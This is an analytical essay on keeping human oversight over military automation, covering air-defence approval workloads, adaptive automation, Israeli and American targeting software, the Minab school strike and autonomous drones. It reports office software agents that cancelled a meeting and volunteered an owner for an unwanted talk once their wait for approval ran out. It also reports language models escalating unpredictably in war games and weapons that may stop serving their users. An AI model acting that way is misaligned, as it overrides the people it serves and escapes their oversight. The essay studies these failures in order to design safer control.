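Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera feeds for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication. People still confirm the targets, allocate munitions and manage the risk of escalation. According to the article, this supervision could become nominal when tired analysts and commanders approve proposals they can't properly re-examine.

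If analysts spent five minutes on each of 12,000 proposals a week, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each. At 20 seconds each, it would take 67 hours, which two people could manage, and it would still count as human approval. The real workload may be smaller because not every identified asset becomes a target.

Ukraine has few people to spare for the more careful arrangement. Front-line units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. The number of people able to judge targets can therefore fall while the number of targets grows.

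The article gives no figures for how long Ukrainian analysts take to review a proposal or how often they reject one, so its warning about empty approval is plausible but unproven. A low rejection rate would not settle the matter, since it could result from good software or careless checking. A force could test how carefully its analysts check by slipping known errors into exercises and counting how many they catch.

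Ukraine has gone further against incoming drones. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each intercept. A Cipher Brief article argues that requiring approval for every intercept in a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire under rules set beforehand. If so, admitting that people can't keep up would be more honest than keeping approval as a formality. The argument is strong when the targets are uncrewed and the airspace is closed, and weaker near air routes, but the article doesn't compare results with and without approval.

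### When a hurried check adds errors

A supervisor can also stop shots that the system should take. Suppose she has 3 seconds per engagement and stops 40% of the wrong engagements and 5% of the right ones. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting, and a stopped shot cannot be taken later. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 announced engagements. W and L again stand for the losses from one wrong engagement and one leaker.

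| Harmless aircraft among the 1,000 | Wrong engagements she prevents | Leakers she adds | Her check helps if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 35 | W is more than 87 times L |
| 10 | 4 | 35 | W is more than 8.7 times L |
| 100 | 40 | 32 | W is more than 0.8 times L |

When almost every target is a missile, a supervisor's hurried check mainly lets missiles through, because she mistakenly blocks shots at some of them. The check is far more useful when the software often selects harmless aircraft. The result also changes if she can only delay a shot for 20 seconds instead of cancelling it, because the battery can still fire at most of the missiles she mistook for harmless aircraft.

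In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. That goes somewhat too far, because the system had correct data but did not determine what the aircraft was. The case still shows that people under attack can replace accurate information with a mistaken belief, so a commander can't assume that adding a person will make an engagement safer.

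### Remedies

Approving engagements by group reduces the number of decisions. If software sorts 20 tracks into four groups by bearing, height and speed, the supervisor has 15 seconds for each group instead of 3 for each track. She can compare the tracks in a group and remove any that don't belong. Cummings and Guerlain's Tomahawk analysis gives some support to this division of work. They would let software search all 128 missiles for those with enough fuel and the right warhead, because that search follows fixed rules, but leave the final choice to a person. But none of the experiments described here tested group approval of air-defence engagements, and a mistaken approval could release several interceptors at once. The software should therefore exclude any track close to an air route from the groups.

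Another option is to alert the supervisor only to doubtful tracks. If the software classifies 17 tracks with high confidence and three with low confidence, she can spend 20 seconds on each of the three. This works only if the software assigns low confidence to tracks it may have misclassified, which Shaya's radar models could not do with unfamiliar vehicles. The software would never alert her to an airliner that it mislabeled with high confidence. Fixed triggers would help, such as sending her every track that is climbing or inside a corridor, however the software classifies it.

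Alerts can also be graded to show how likely a problem is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on aircraft collision warnings, calls for more research on the benefits of this approach. A navy should therefore test graded alerts with its own crews before relying on them.

The display should make the current mode obvious, because an officer who thinks an automatic battery is semi-automatic will wait for a request for approval that never comes. It should also show which engagement comes next, how long the officer has to stop it and how many automatic shots remain. Cowen and Williams argue that no amount of training can make up for a display that hides what the automation is doing. They cite a display for ship-defence teams that showed completed, current and emerging tasks, so operators spent less effort searching raw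 data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, recommends consistent design across systems and upgrades, because interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

Experimental support for better displays is mixed. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from failures, but they had too few studies to rule out a benefit. Explanations helped in *Black Box Warfare*, but an officer can't read one in 3 seconds. Cowen and Williams also want users to question the machine's proposals and plan for contingencies, and they prefer that a person consent to each action. They make an exception when almost no time is left, so their approach is mainly useful before the raid.

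There is better evidence for training crews on automation failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced such failures in training checked the system's advice more carefully later, although some still followed wrong advice. Ordinary experience is less dependable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not reported. Crews should therefore practise with false tracks, wrong labels and missing warnings, as well as raids in which everything works. The failure rate in training also matters, because if the simulator mislabels one track in 20 and the real system one in 5,000, crews may learn to stop too many shots at real missiles.

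A commander can also limit the number of engagements per supervisor. If there are 20 engagements a minute and each takes a supervisor 8 seconds, they create 160 seconds of work every minute, so the battery needs at least three supervisors. It needs four to keep each supervisor busy no more than 80% of the time, the level at which waits were still fairly short in the earlier calculation. Engagements announced per minute are a better basis for the limit than tracks on the screen, because a hundred tracks with no announced engagement may need less attention than ten announced engagements.

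A large enough raid will produce more tracks than the supervisors can check, and they will not have time to decide what should happen to the rest. The commander has to decide that beforehand. If she sets the same default for every track, the battery will treat an unchecked airliner the same way as an unchecked missile. She could instead let the battery keep firing at low, fast tracks over the sea but make it hold fire on everything else until someone has checked it.

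## Raising and lowering the level of automation in combat

The commander can decide before a raid which tracks the battery may engage without an officer's approval, but she must also decide when that permission begins and ends, because the level of automation has to change during the fighting. If the air base stays in its mass-raid posture all night, the battery may fire at friendly aircraft coming home, but if the base stays at heightened alert, missiles get through while an officer reviews tracks one by one.

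### Who or what changes the level

In adaptable automation, a person raises or lowers the level of automation. In adaptive automation, the machine does so in response to the situation, the person's performance or physical signs of strain. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "flexible autonomy" for both. The French ethics committee's Recommendation 6 would let command and its delegates change the level, which is adaptable automation.

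An officer who sets the level of automation herself knows what it is, and an investigator can later find out who chose it. But she has to monitor her own capacity, according to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022), and that is hardest when she is busiest. With twelve missiles on the screen, she may be absorbed in the third before she realises that she will have time for only eight. The same paper cites a finding that adaptable automation improves overall performance only to a limited extent. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that letting people choose how much information the automation gave them did not make them use the automation more accurately than a fixed setting did.

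Adaptive automation makes that choice for the officer. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes two dangers for small crews with highly automated equipment. Information may overwhelm them in intense periods, and in slack periods they may not learn enough about the situation to step in later. Adaptive automation could take work from the crew when they are overloaded and give some back when they are not. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of earlier studies, reports that it reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. People trusted it more appropriately when they could see each change and quickly override it, whereas hidden or badly timed changes could erode trust and narrow their attention. The review covers industry, whereas in combat an enemy might try to trigger a change at the wrong moment.

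The machine also needs a reliable sign that it should act. De Greef and Arciszewski found a weakness in each of the usual signs. A tactical event, such as a sixth missile crossing the horizon, doesn't indicate how busy the operator is. A fall in her performance comes too late, since in air defence it may mean that a missile has already got through. Brain activity and heart rate indicate workload, but using them still raises unsolved technical and conceptual problems. One may be that an officer's heart rate also rises when she is frightened but coping well.

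For air defence, an event is the best of these triggers because the crew can predict it and check it afterwards. Counting the tracks awaiting approval, as well as those arriving, would make the trigger more sensitive to the officer's workload. The software could then propose the higher level of automation and an officer could confirm it with one key press, which would combine the two designs but add a few seconds.

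### Passing on a decision that nobody has made

The officer may be too busy even to confirm. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) studthe question of what software should do when it asks a person for a decision and gets no answer. The researchers call a planned sequence of handovers a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means the software asks the human (H), waits up to five minutes and then decides by itself (A). D stands for a step that allows more time, such as postponing a meeting.

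The researchers arrived at this idea after their own office software failed. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, each researcher had a software agent that rescheduled meetings and offered its owner as a speaker. An early version learned when to ask its owner for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted alone. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its owner for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

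An air-defence system can fail in both ways, by waiting too long for approval or by firing when an unused veto window closes.

Scerri and colleagues calculate what a strategy is worth from the quality of each party's decision and the cost of waiting. If the quality of each party's decisions stays constant, the value of asking a person for up to T seconds and then letting the machine decide is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (1 − P(T)) × (Q_A − W(T))

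Here p(t) is the probability density of the person answering at time t, and P(T) is the probability that they answer by the time limit T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the person's and the machine's decisions, and W is the loss from the delay. A longer limit makes an answer from the person more likely but lengthens the wait.

Suppose the officer's answer times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 seconds. With a 20-second limit, 14% of the decisions pass to the machine. If the raid doubles her average to 20 seconds, 37% do. The machine therefore decides more of the doubtful cases when the officer has the least time to notice its mistakes.

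The software could end the sequence by firing or by holding fire, depending on the track. For a climbing aircraft, it could prompt the officer for 10 seconds, prompt a second officer for another 10, and then hold fire until someone answers. It could instead fire after the same unanswered prompts if the track is low and fast over the sea. The crew can also gain time by delaying one shot while the others continue.

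In Scerri and colleagues' deployed system, the software computed the best sequence. It made thousands of decisions over several months, and users asked for a way to forbid certain actions, which the team added. In experiments, the agent acted alone more often when the penalty for extending the time limit was very low or very high than when it was moderate. A crew is unlikely to expect that pattern, which is a good reason to write the sequences before a battle instead of having software compute them during one. A wrongly cancelled meeting also does far less harm than a wrong engagement, and no colleague tried to exploit the time limit, as an enemy might.

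### Delegating by task

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, model automation on how people delegate work. If a supervisor and a subordinate divide a job into the same tasks and subtasks, the supervisor can delegate all or any part of it. The level of automation is then defined by the roles and permissions assigned across those tasks. An order such as "defend the seaward side against low missiles for ten minutes with 16 interceptors" delegates tracking, ranking, weapon assignment and firing together, while the officer keeps every decision about aircraft. They argue that such flexibility can improve awareness, workload and performance.

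Eight German Air Force pilots, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado, tried this kind of delegation in a cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew a fighter and led uncrewed combat aircraft (three in one mission) on reconnaissance and attack tasks. Enemy air-defence sites appeared without warning. In two missions, the pilots placed every task in the plan by hand. In two others, they had help from a planning program and could choose how much to leave to it. They could assign a task to the whole team or to one aircraft, and if they chose one aircraft, they could also set the task's place in that aircraft's list or its exact start time.

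| Measure | By hand | With the planning program |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to delegate a task | 0.9 s longer | 0.9 s shorter |
| Planning errors | 3 | 2 |
| Average time to find and correct an error | About 180 s | About 20 s |

The 0.9-second difference excludes delegations that took more than 20 seconds. Most of those were done by hand, and they were often slow because moving one task meant rescheduling others, so the figure probably understates the program's benefit. But the comparison draws on more than 400 delegations by only eight people, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Five errors are too few to show which method causes fewer errors.

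The pilots put most single-aircraft tasks at a particular place in the aircraft's list, but some pilots mainly chose the aircraft and left the order to the program. In complex situations that needed several aircraft, the pilots gave the task to the team 81% of the time, which was 9.5 seconds faster on average than dividing it up themselves. The program turned those orders into 105 tasks for individual aircraft. The pilots later moved nine of these, all of which the program had given to the pilot's own fighter.

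This is good evidence that trained people can work with several levels of delegation in one mission, but weak evidence about how well they supervise a faulty program, because the researchers had not yet built realistic failures into it. They also concluded that delegating could take too long when time is critical. An air-defence crew should therefore define its tasks before the raid and choose among them when the raid begins.

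### A procedure for changing the level

An officer who needs 8 seconds per approval has time to approve shots at eight missiles flying at 300 m/s. If the trigger for raising the level of automation is six tracks that fit the target profile, she still has 22 seconds to spare when it is reached, which gives her time to think before she switches. The next table assumes that the air base's battery is already tracking twelve such missiles and may fire at up to 20 km. It uses the same interceptors and checking time as before and ignores the cap on shots.

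| Level raised after the missiles cross the horizon | Shots in turn at each missile | Average number of the twelve that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 s | 3 | 0.3 |
| 51 to 69 s | 2 | 1.1 |
| 70 to 82 s | 1 | 3.6 |
| After 82 s | 0 | 12 |

Waiting 50 seconds has no downside in this example, partly because the battery may not fire for the first 25. The crew can use the time to confirm that no airliner is nearby, or to make a 30-second call to headquarters. If the missiles fly at 900 m/s, there is no time for the call. The battery gets one shot at each missile, and only if someone raises the level of automation within 25 seconds, so the officer on watch needs the authority to raise it herself.

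Raising and lowering the level of automation need different rules. Only an officer with engagement authority should be able to raise it, and only to a setting the force has tested. Any officer on the crew should be able to stop a shot or return one sector to human approval of each shot, because any of them may be the first to recognise a friendly aircraft. Lowering the level everywhere at once could let missiles through, so only the officer in charge should make that decision.

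A force can lock some decisions to human approval before a mission, so that nobody can automate them during it. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in a concept for fleets of uncrewed naval boats, developed at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In this concept, routine manoeuvres run automatically, while safety-critical actions wait for a person. An air base could lock shots at crewed aircraft to human approval in the same way.

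However, the lock is weaker than it sounds, because in van Tuijn and colleagues' design "human-approved" actions also go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. The operator therefore has only a veto. A lock protects an airliner only if the battery holds its fire when the operator does not respond. Four naval experts assessed the designs, two in each round, and preferred different levels of automation for different steps of a decision.

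The higher level of automation should also expire. The base can set it to end after ten minutes, or sooner if three minutes pass without a track that fits the profile. The officer can report to the higher commander with a prepared message giving the area, the end time and the number of shots. The commander can then warn pilots, correct the officer's picture of the airspace or order her to lower the level.

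If the base loses its link to headquarters, the officer is still beside the battery and can supervise it. She should keep the current level until it expires, and renew it only while she can see an attack that fits the profile. An uncrewed boat that loses contact with its only operator has nobody to supervise it, so its permission to start new engagements should end. A broken link should not raise the level or widen the operating limits in either case.

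### One raid, minute by minute

The base starts on heightened alert, with two officers on duty. It has headquarters' permission to raise the level of automation if at least six missiles appear. All the times are invented.

| Time after the warning | Event | Response | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Headquarters warns of missiles about nine minutes away | The officer asks the airport about every flight within 110 km and prepares the automatic mode | Approval |
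| 4:00 | The last airliner lands | The airport confirms that no civilian aircraft is left in the area | Approval |
| 9:00 | Twelve missiles cross the horizon at 300 m/s | The second officer confirms that the airspace check is current | Approval |
| 9:10 | The missiles are 24.6 km away | The first officer raises the level for up to ten minutes and 16 shots, and reports it | Automatic for missiles |
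| 9:25 | The missiles reach 20 km | The battery fires twelve interceptors | Automatic for missiles |
| 9:53 | Four missiles survive | The battery fires its last four automatic shots | Automatic for missiles |
| 10:11 | One missile survives, 6.4 km away | The officer renews the allowance in 4 seconds, and the battery fires | Automatic for missiles |
| 10:21 | The interceptor destroys the last missile | The three-minute clock starts | Automatic for missiles |
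| 11:00 | Thirty propeller drones appear, and the link to headquarters fails | The first officer starts approving shots at the drones | Automatic for missiles |
| 12:51 | No new missile has appeared | The display gives 30 seconds' notice, and the second officer reviews the tracks | Automatic for missiles |
| 13:21 | The clock runs out | The second officer takes over approvals for missiles, and the guns return to firing only towards the sea | Approval |
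| 14:00 | A friendly jet approaches low and fast over land, outside its corridor and without a coded reply | The second officer refuses the shot and calls the pilot | Approval |
| 15:00 | The first officer approves the last shot at a drone | Both officers check for targets that are still flying | Approval |
| 20:00 | The link returns | The officers send their log, and headquarters confirms heightened alert | Approval |

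If the automatic mode had run for its full ten minutes, it would still have been on at 14:00, and the battery would have fired at the jet once it came within 10 km. Returning to approval early protected the pilot and barely weakened the defence, because the crew could have raised the level again in 10 seconds, without losing a shot, if a second wave of missiles had appeared instead. The main limit on defending against a second wave would have been the seven interceptors left.

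The base can hand approvals for missiles back to a human early only because it has a second officer. The first was approving a shot at a drone every 8 seconds and could not also have learned the positions of returning aircraft. A base with one officer on duty might do better to let her finish with the drones before she takes back approvals for missiles, provided that headquarters or the pilots' controller can keep friendly aircraft away until then.

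### Two proposals from 2026

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose tying the level of automation to the mission and its risk. They work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity. They describe five levels, from software that gathers data and makes recommendations to systems that direct their own actions in complex surroundings. Humans would be more involved in high-risk situations, while systems could have more autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent ones. A person would have to take part in any decision that crossed a defined escalation threshold, and the system would keep auditable records.

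The thresholds and records fit the procedure above. The rule for choosing a level is less useful, because a missile attack near an air route is both risky and urgent, and Annett and Giordano don't explain which should take priority. Setting the level separately for missiles and crewed aircraft resolves much of the conflict. Annett and Giordano also argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. That is fair in principle, but in the supervision experiments described earlier, people often became less engaged as automation increased. The essay includes no test of whether training or enforced reviews can prevent this.

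In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea of human control with one borrowed from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. The commander would set a machine's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine would act within them without constant supervision. They argue that control through a continuous radio link slows the machine and gives the enemy something to jam.

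They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. She tells it to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down and only informs her, as the delay adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

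Letting an ambulance relax its limits when it loses its link is sensible, since waiting could kill the soldier. The same rule would be dangerous in a weapon, because its limits would loosen just when nobody could check it, and an enemy could trigger this by jamming the link. Hepworth and colleagues intend their model for all military AI, so they need to specify which limits a machine may relax and which it may not. For example, a vehicle might choose a slower road without permission, but a weapons battery should never add a new kind of target.

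Annett and Giordano's checkpoints are more useful while the crew can reach its superiors, and Hepworth and colleagues' advance instructions are more useful when it can't. A force could adopt both for an air base if the instructions included fixed limits and an end time.

### What can go wrong with a change

Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion about who is in control as a disadvantage of their design. An officer who believes that the battery is still automatic may watch a missile approach while the battery waits for her approval. This mistake is easier to make with flexible systems because they can have so many settings. If each of four target classes can be automatic or not in each of three sectors, there are 4,096 combinations. Nobody could remember or test them all, so a force should limit its crews to a few named postures. Both officers should also acknowledge every change.

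The level of automation can stay high after a raid because lowering it feels risky. An officer who lowers it just before a second wave will have to explain why, but she usually won't have to explain leaving it high. Yet the danger to friendly aircraft may grow when the missiles stop. At the invented rates used earlier, automatic fire would add 0.15 wrong engagements if ten friendly aircraft returned while the level was still high, five times as many as during the raid. The crew should therefore have to justify keeping the level high, not lowering it.

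Returning control abruptly can leave the officer with too many decisions at once. If the battery returns five undecided tracks together, she needs 40 seconds to approve or refuse them all, and she may have spent the last ten minutes watching something else. The 30-second notice in the example gives her some time to prepare. The battery can also finish engagements it has already begun and return the slowest targets first, since those leave her the most time.

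An enemy who knows what makes a crew raise the level of automation can try to create those conditions when friendly aircraft are in the air, or repeat them until the crew leaves the level high. Secrecy about the trigger helps, but the crew shouldn't depend on it. The operating limits must be safe even if the enemy chooses when the level goes up, so the shot cap, the friendly corridor and the rule on crewed aircraft should apply at every level.

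### When automated systems react to each other

Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur in Belgium warns in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* that an enemy's machines may also respond to the change, faster than either side's commanders can follow. Lambert wrote the essay for the French army's website, where it carries a note that it isn't an official position.

Lambert starts from the general behaviour of complex systems, in which many interacting objects can produce collective patterns that nobody designed. If one side's autonomous weapons respond to the other's, each response may provoke a stronger one, and a small disturbance that would normally die out can grow. Weapons that keep learning during the fight are also a danger, because they may stop serving their users' purposes. Both attacker and defender could lose control. Lambert concludes that a state may be exposed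 if it gives up such weapons, but may be unable to control them if it uses them.

The strength of the feedback can be measured by r, the average number of further shots that each shot provokes, counting both sides. If r is below 1, a single shot leads on average to 1/(1 − r) shots in total, including itself. That is 2 shots when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If r is 1 or above, the exchange can continue until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out. When r is close to 1, a small change in the software's settings could therefore greatly change the number of shots fired.

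Automatic missile defence should have a low r, because a destroyed missile can't respond and its owner expected the defence to fire. r would be higher for a system that automatically struck the launcher, or for armed drones from two countries patrolling the same border. Lambert's argument is therefore more worrying for automated counterattack than for the base's battery. The argument also rests on an analogy with other complex systems, drawn partly from the mathematician Charles Hadlock's work on collapse. Lambert gives no example of two weapon systems that behaved this way.

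War games provide a little evidence. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described a game in 2020 in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The result of a single game depends heavily on what its designers assume about the machines. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries, and all five showed some tendency to escalate in ways hard to predict. Those models were choosing national policy, which is very different from checking whether a track fits a profile, as air-defence software does. Neither exercise can provide a realistic value for r.

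Lambert proposes three safeguards. States should strengthen the legal review of new weapons through international agreements. They should also cooperate on intelligence, using AI to detect threats early, perhaps through a body modelled on the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. Any automated defence should stay under meaningful human control and keep to the purpose its commanders gave it.

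The comparison with the test ban is optimistic, because monitoring stations can detect a nuclear explosion from far away but can't detect a change in a weapon's software. Lambert's third safeguard is more practical, because a force can build it into the operating limits without waiting for a treaty. A cap of 16 shots limits the battery's part in any exchange, and a time limit ends it even if the battery never reaches the cap. Requiring a person to approve every strike on a launcher would also slow the exchange at the point where it is most likely to escalate, and give the two governments time to contact each other.

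## Applying the argument to strikes on ground targets

An air-defence crew can't choose when to decide, because the enemy has already launched the missiles, but a commander attacking a ground target usually can. She may wait for a newer satellite image, ask a second analyst or drop the target, and often the only consequence is a later strike. The main reason for letting the air base's battery fire by itself is that people can't keep up, and that reason therefore doesn't automatically apply to a strike.

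An attacker can still have good reason to move fast, because hitting many radars and launchers at once gives the enemy no time to hide the rest or fire back. But she has to weigh that advantage against the extra mistakes that come with speed, and she can get part of the advantage by striking the targets she has checked and leaving the others for the next day.

### When the attacker is short of time

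Some targets move before anyone can check them. Suppose mobile missile launchers stay in one place for a random time that averages 30 minutes. A 20-second check would lose about 1% of them, a five-minute check 15% and a half-hour check 63%. A building doesn't move, so even a half-hour check wouldn't lose it. Much of the checking can also happen while the weapon is in flight. A drone at 50 m/s takes 200 seconds to fly 10 km, and a person can call it off during that time as long as its link holds.

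Striking a launcher that is about to fire at a city is similar to the defensive case, because people may die if the decision comes late. That reason doesn't apply to an empty launcher returning to a garage. "Fleeting" describes only how long a target stays in view, so a commander also needs to ask what the target will do if it escapes.

When soldiers are under fire, the enemy does determine how much time they have to decide. A platoon that is about to lose its position can't wait half an hour for a second opinion. But the target is usually close to the soldiers, so a mistake may hit the people the strike was meant to protect. In the Afghan firefight that Ramos described, the fire he authorised wounded two Rangers. The exception is also narrow, since it covers a gun that is shelling the platoon but not a depot 50 km behind that gun.

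Jamming can cut the operator off from the weapon even when there is plenty of time for a human decision. The weapon can then abort the attack, continue against the target a person picked, or search for a target by itself. The machine takes over the choice of what to hit only in the last case, and a failed link doesn't show that this is necessary.

### How software produces a list of targets

A decision-support system for targeting uses satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and older databases. Recognition models mark objects in the images, such as a vehicle or a new building, and other software matches them by place and time with existing records. The system can then propose that a site is, say, a headquarters, rank it against other targets and suggest a weapon. People may approve the result at several points: an analyst accepts the site as a target, an authorised officer puts it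 on the strike list, and a commander orders the strike.

Three approvals can share an error if everyone reads the same record, as can the battery's combined checks. If the analyst, the officer and the commander each miss a wrong label 20% of the time, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases if they worked independently. But that rate may stay near 20% if the officer and the commander see only what the analyst accepted.

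Most of what outsiders know about Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza comes from journalists and unnamed officers. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, printed accounts from six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army relied on its list after a sample check found about 90% of the labels correct. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the army's account in Outlook India (2026), analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

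The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer can approve every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. The public still doesn't know how long a typical review took, how often reviewers refused a target, or how many people on the list the army attacked. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) repeats that operators took "mere seconds" but adds no evidence. If the officers' account is right, the haste was largely a choice. They said the army often struck suspects at home, where it could usually have spent a few more minutes checking without losing the target.

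American forces used a similar kind of software against Iran in 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that staff can plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Admiral Cooper said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

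Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if analysts turned those points of interest into targets, but no published record shows how many they rejected.

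The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared much of the list beforehand, so 86 seconds is not the time they spent reviewing each target. In one 40-hour week, 25 analysts could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 sites, comparing old and new images. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have done this work first or left unchecked sites out of the opening strikes.

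### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International put the toll at 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

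Within two weeks, American investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. By mid-October the Pentagon still hadn't released them, and officials intended to wait until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public knowledge of the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials, who spoke mainly to CNN and Bloomberg.

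The best-supported part of the account is that the targeting data was wrong. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the military compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst identified some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school also had its own website. Anyone can check the images and the website, but the report of the analyst's note depends on officials.

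The case against particular people is weaker. CNN's sources said the targeting system displayed warnings about outdated records and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. The sources also said analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

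That order of work makes sense for hitting targets, because launchers, unlike buildings, can move. It makes much less sense for protecting civilians. A missile aimed at a launcher's old position will often hit empty ground, but one aimed at a former military building will hit whoever has moved in.

CNN also linked the strike to staff cuts. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dissolved a wider programme, which ProPublica describes. The cuts are well documented, but nobody has shown that a larger team would have reviewed this site and found the school.

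Accounts of the software's role differ. Bloomberg's sources said that investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, because some Central Command staff had expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Semafor's sources blamed people. Palantir answered that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. These claims are compatible if Maven worked as its makers intended and its users assumed it was making a check that it wasn't, which is a form of automation bias. CNN's report of on-screen warnings is consistent with this explanation, since a general notice that a record is old doesn't show that the building has become a school.

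Nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify it as a target, and the answer isn't public. Outside bodies have judged the strike without settling that question. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence in the strike as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd.

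After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. This seems a good use of automation, because comparing thousands of images is slow, dull work. Minab is therefore poor evidence against letting software analyse intelligence, though it is better evidence against using all the time the software saves to hit more targets.

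### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

A building's record can be wrong for years before a strike, whereas the difficulty with a small attack drone comes in the last few seconds. Most such drones depend on a pilot who watches their video over a radio link, which jammers often cut just before impact. The "last mile" modules described earlier provide terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software stores what it looks like, and the drone then steers by its own camera.

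In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that this kind of automation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from 6.7 to 1.3. The gain would be smaller where there is little jamming and pilots are already good, so the ranges can't be used to forecast a particular unit's results. The drone-software firm Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year. Ukraine was then building millions of drones, so the kits would have reached only a small share of them.

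The technology has spread since. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that both sides were fielding drones that can fly, hunt and strike with little human control, and sometimes with none in the last seconds. In an attack in 2025, three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and decided together when to strike, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*. The account doesn't suggest that the drones also picked the position.

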